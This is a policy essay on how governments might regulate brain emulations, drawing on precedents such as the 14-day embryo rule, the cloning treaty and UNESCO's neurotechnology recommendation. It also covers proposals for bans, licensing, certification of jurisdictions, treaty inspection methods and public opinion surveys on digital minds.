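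In 2016 two teams grew human embryos for about 13 days and then stopped because of the 14-day rule. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer experiments off its list of prohibited work and allowed them after special review, where local law permits. The society thus relaxed its guideline soon after it began to constrain research, but the laws have been harder to change. Britain's fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, which would need an act of Parliament. This is a fairly good reason to put an emulation limit into law while it would still restrict little research.

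In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning people, a practice hardly any state wanted to defend. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain, China and South Korea wanted to allow. The General Assembly eventually settled for a non-binding declaration. A treaty against all animal emulation could fail in the same way, by losing states that might have accepted a ban on only painful runs.

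The proposed moratorium on germline editing was more flexible. Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) made the proposal in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, after He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. They asked governments to promise not to allow the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then permit a particular use if it gave notice and consulted others. Some scientists objected that a moratorium would be hard to lift, and preferred to set standards for eventual use. Governments never made the joint promise, but Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies already prohibited heritable genome editing.

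Those national bans leave gaps. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million, had considered the United Arab Emirates as a place to edit embryos. The company says it is doing only preclinical research, and so far the evidence shows only an interest in moving.

The Biological Weapons Convention has the widest membership of the four and probably the worst record of compliance. States spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits to check compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would miss cheats and expose defence and commercial secrets. A member can complain about a breach of the convention to the UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. Russia complained in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of breaching it, and only China voted with Russia.

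Secret brain emulation would resemble secret weapons research more than gene editing. An edited embryo that survives becomes a child whom others can test, whereas a painful emulation run leaves only files. One Soviet weapons programme stayed largely hidden for about 18 years even though it needed dozens of sites.

### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

The closest thing to a global agreement on brain technology is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2025. According to Smedley (2025), it took effect on 12 November after six years of work. The main negotiating meeting brought together 160 experts and representatives of 80 countries (Feinholz, 2026, *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*).

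UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology is mostly about people who use brain devices and people on whom others use them. According to UNESCO's guide to the text, employers may introduce such devices only if workers opt in, and schools should be cautious with them. States should also stop anyone from using neurotechnology for social control.

The recommendation almost certainly doesn't protect emulations. Feinholz reports that it defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that directly measure, access, monitor, analyse, predict or modulate the nervous system. A running emulation does none of these things unless somebody connects it to a nervous system. If a hospital used an emulation of a patient's brain to predict the effects of surgery, a lawyer could argue that the definition covers the emulation, but the recommendation would still protect the patient rather than the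 emulation.

Animal emulations are further outside the scope of UNESCO's neurotechnology recommendation. The *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) "focuses on humans only", though it acknowledges that animals in research raise important considerations. The guide to the adopted text likewise describes technologies that interact with the human nervous system.

UNESCO's rules on data could matter more. They cover information about the nervous system's structure as well as its activity, so a map of a person's brain would count as neural data. UNESCO tells states to require explicit consent or some other legal basis before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares such data. A company that scanned a client's brain would then need a legal basis for giving the map to someone else. This might prevent some unwanted emulations, but it would not limit what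 an operator did to an emulation that the client had agreed to.

Under the 2024 draft, states should also forbid law enforcement from using neurotechnology to interrogate people without their consent. A state that emulated an enemy scientist and interrogated the emulation could argue that this rule did not apply because it was questioning software rather than a person.

UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology ethics is not legally binding. UN News (2025) describes it as guidance that can form the basis of national policies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that it could still lead to binding law, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act. But the 2024 draft left states to monitor their own progress, with help from UNESCO. The United States, where Eon Systems and Neuralink are based, is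 also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

UNESCO could write a similar recommendation on emulation or extend the existing one to cover emulations. If the work began in 2027 and also took six years, states would adopt the text in 2033. It would give governments a shared vocabulary, which they would need before negotiating anything stronger.

### A ban, licences and certified countries

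Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposes the strictest rule. Until 2050, the whole world would ban any work meant to create "synthetic phenomenology", which is consciousness in artificial hardware, and any work that "knowingly risks" creating it. His argument has three steps:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could add an enormous amount of suffering, and perhaps irreversibly.
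3. Nobody can calculate that risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to different kinds of hardware.

Metzinger also wants governments to fund research on artificial suffering and revise the ban as knowledge improves, either lifting it before 2050 or extending it. He lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself. If developers could block any one of these, they would prevent suffering. That might eventually allow exemptions for some AI systems, but it offers less to emulation, because an accurate emulation of a mouse that met all four conditions would meet them too.

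Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls the proposed moratorium unsound as formulated because it rests on a category error. That objection to comparing machines with minds seems weaker when the machine copies a brain's causal organisation. The bigger problem for emulation is that the ban applies to risks taken "knowingly". A company that sincerely believed software could not suffer would not knowingly be risking anything, so the ban would mainly restrain people who worried about suffering. A regulator could fix this by listing the kinds of model the ban covers, whatever their developers believe.

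Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to solve the problem could produce the first artificial suffering. Researchers might have to build a fairly faithful mouse emulation to learn which measurements of it indicate pain.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes licences instead of a ban in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). A company would need one if it was trying to create a system that might be sentient, or if its work carried even a small risk of doing so by accident. To get a licence, it would have to sign up to a code of good practice that included transparency about its work. If no code existed, the company might have to help pay for one. Birch also wants rules to be written before the technology arrives, so that they cover credible future risks as well as present ones.

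A licensing code suits emulation well because it could start with record-keeping and a limit on painful runs, then add rules on copying or deletion later. Unlike Metzinger's ban, it would also apply to a company that denied any risk, because the regulator would decide who needed a licence.

The main danger is that the industry would write its own rules, because the field is so small that most experts on a drafting committee would be operators, their employees or their former students. A government could reserve seats for animal welfare specialists and pay for the drafting, but the committee would still rely on operators for technical facts.

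A licence also applies only in the country that issues it. Trager et al. (2023) propose addressing this for civilian AI by having an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, if their laws and enforcement meet an agreed standard. Certified states could then refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. In a stricter version, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

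GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares its proposed organisation with existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. For brain emulation, such an organisation might check that a country licensed mammal models, inspected large computing sites and punished the falsification of records. This would be simpler than a market-access rule, which would require customs officers to judge each drug's development file.

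The trade restrictions put more pressure on outsiders as more states join. Suppose adopting the standard costs a state 3 units, and each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5. An outsider facing four members loses only 2 by staying out, so it doesn't join, but with eight members it would lose 4 and does better by joining. The first few members therefore need another reason to join, such as voters who care about emulations. Restricting trade also costs the members something.

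Members would probably never exclude a very large economy. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but by late 2025 it had not blacklisted Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Excluding the United States or China, two of the countries most likely to lead in emulation, would be much harder. There is also little trade in emulation services to restrict at present. The proposal does not cover military and intelligence systems, which would need a second agreement.

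### How inspectors could check

An agreement on emulation would need ways to find the computers, identify what they run and judge whether a run broke the rules. The methods range from ordinary record-keeping to inspection by digital minds.

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Counting large computers | Where someone could run a human emulation | Satellite images and sales records exist; a worldwide register doesn't |
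| Checking records from the chips | What the computers ran | Some of the hardware features exist; treaty use is untested |
| Digital inspectors that forget | Whether a private computer hid a breach | Speculative, though AI can already read code and logs |
| Joint teams of emulated monitors | Whether any member of a pact was cheating | Speculative; requires human emulations |

Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so counting them could begin at the factory. Each maker would report the serial numbers of the chips it sold, and each owner would report where its chips were. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of the reported locations and check satellite images for large undeclared sites. They would still miss smuggled chips and any that a state made in secret.

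Suppose a country has registered one million processors and is secretly running a human emulation on 20,000 of them. Inspectors who examined 150 processors at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was running the emulation. For a mouse emulation on 16 processors, they would have to examine about 170,000 for the same chance. Sampling could therefore support a treaty on human emulations but probably not one on mouse emulations.

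An operator could pause an emulation when inspectors arrived, so the inspectors would need to know what had run earlier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on training large AI models, which inspectors could adapt for emulations. Each chip would record a digital fingerprint of its data at intervals. The owner would keep the full data and later show inspectors that it matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of the work to check the owner's account of what the chips had run.

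Inspectors could check whether a model is a brain emulation by comparing the wiring in its records with known brain maps. A close match would be good evidence, and this method would avoid the mistake of judging the model by its behaviour. But a treaty that banned causing distress would also require inspectors to recognise distress, and nobody has validated a way to measure it in an emulated brain. The treaty could instead ban specific inputs, such as signals that imitate a burn. That would be easier to check, though it would miss distress from other causes.

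States and companies will resist inspections that expose their secrets, as the failed talks on biological weapons showed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving a digital inspector full access to a private computer. It would report only whether it had found a crime, then discard its memories of everything else. If its source code were public, all sides could check how it worked. Today's AI models could probably do part of this, such as searching an operator's logs for undeclared runs.

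If two rival states build an automated inspector together, it would be hard to trust because the more skilled state could hide a flaw that the other fails to notice. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements. The less skilled state could design the system and let the more skilled one examine it, but this works only if the less skilled state can build something capable enough. They also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. An inspector would need the operator's keys as well as access to the machine.

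Shulman describes a more elaborate arrangement for states already governed by emulations. Each state would contribute copies of emulations it trusted to a joint monitoring team. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. All its members would see the same information, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The states would also regularly reset the monitors to an earlier saved version, so that a country could admit them without fearing that they would take its military secrets home.

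Monitoring by emulations that are copied and reset couldn't protect the first human emulations, because the monitors would have to be human emulations themselves. It might also conflict with the standard the monitors were enforcing. A rule that limited copying and resetting would need an exception for monitors, or states would have to recruit emulations that freely agreed to lose their memories.

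An agreement can hold even if inspectors don't catch every breach immediately. In the repeated standards game, two patient governments kept their bargain even when cheating could stay hidden for ten years. Chip inspections might well find a secret human emulation within that time. For a mouse emulation running on two servers, rewarding employees who report breaches would probably work better than any of these methods.

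### Whether enough countries want a rule

Governments will pay for inspections only if they value the result. The best-known survey of public attitudes to AI sentience, the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, questioned about 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69 percent backed a worldwide ban on "the development of sentience in robots/AIs".

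That apparently strong support for Metzinger's proposal may reflect many respondents' worry about AI in general, since 63 percent also supported banning AI that is smarter than people. Only 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. People can want to prevent conscious machines without wanting to spend much on them once they exist.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, surveyed 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems with subjective experience. More people in both groups supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Most people in both groups wanted AI developers to introduce safeguards now against the risks from these systems, which could include risks to people. An emulated mouse might attract more sympathy than an AI system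 because it copies an animal, but these results don't show whether it would.

Experts mostly take the possibility of digital minds seriously. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 specialists when computers would first have subjective experience. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, the year Metzinger's ban would end. Caviola and Saad chose people who already worked on relevant subjects, who may be more inclined than others to think digital minds are possible. The forecasts also cover every kind of digital mind, so they are of little use for predicting when anyone will emulate a mouse brain.

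Nobody seems to have surveyed representative samples in several countries about emulations. The nearest substitute is the European Commission's 2023 Eurobarometer on animal welfare, which covered more than 26,000 people across all 27 EU countries. Of those surveyed, 84 percent said their country should protect farmed animals better than it did then, and 60 percent said they would pay more for products from farms that treated animals well. People who doubt that software can suffer would presumably pay less to protect an emulation. The EU is still the large market most likely to act first, given those views and its restrictions on animal-tested cosmetics and seal products.

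There is even less evidence on what people in China would accept. The two leading rivals have at least discussed limits on AI. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi did so in 2026, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Their talks concerned human control of AI, so they don't show whether either government would limit research for the sake of emulations.

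### Agreeing before anyone profits

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that nobody yet has an incentive to discount the interests of emulations, because useful ones are not imminent, whereas current AI systems already make money for their owners. They use this to explain why people can think more impartially about emulations, but it also supports negotiating international agreements early. A government that doesn't know whether it will lead or lag in emulation has less reason to write rules that favour its own companies.

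The 14-day limit on embryo research supports this argument, since governments adopted it decades before it stopped any experiment. But the cloning treaty failed despite its early timing. Nobody was selling cloned embryos in 2001, but states disagreed about the moral status of embryos, and they could disagree just as deeply about the moral status of software.

It is also hard to write a good rule for something that doesn't exist yet. Bradley and Saad's fictional story of Emma, a human emulation, unintentionally illustrates this. After AI causes several disasters in the 2030s, governments ban any system more advanced than a certain language model. Decades later, a company builds Emma legally because her developers don't use that kind of model. An early emulation treaty could have the same weakness if it defined emulations by today's methods, such as building models from electron microscope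 images.

Emma's developers start with a composite of thousands of people's brain scans and adjust it by trial and error. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking even resembles dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before it becomes coherent. If she could suffer during that time, a rule that covered only finished, accurate emulations would miss nearly all of that suffering. A treaty should therefore also cover building and testing models, even though a half-built model is less likely to be conscious.

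Governments could agree on the treaty's purpose now and let a technical body update the thresholds, as Birch's approach would allow. They would need to limit that body's power to relax the rules, or companies would press it to do so as soon as the rules became expensive. The treaty could let the body extend the rules by majority vote but require unanimity to weaken them. Cautious states would like that arrangement, but others might refuse to join a treaty so hard to loosen.

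The best time to negotiate also depends on the animal. Eon Systems has already raised money partly on the promise of emulation, and hobbyists run fly models for fun. No drug company yet depends on an emulated mouse, so limiting painful runs of mouse emulations would cost today's companies almost nothing. That could change quickly once a painkiller developed with such runs reached the market, because patients would have a reason to oppose the limit too.
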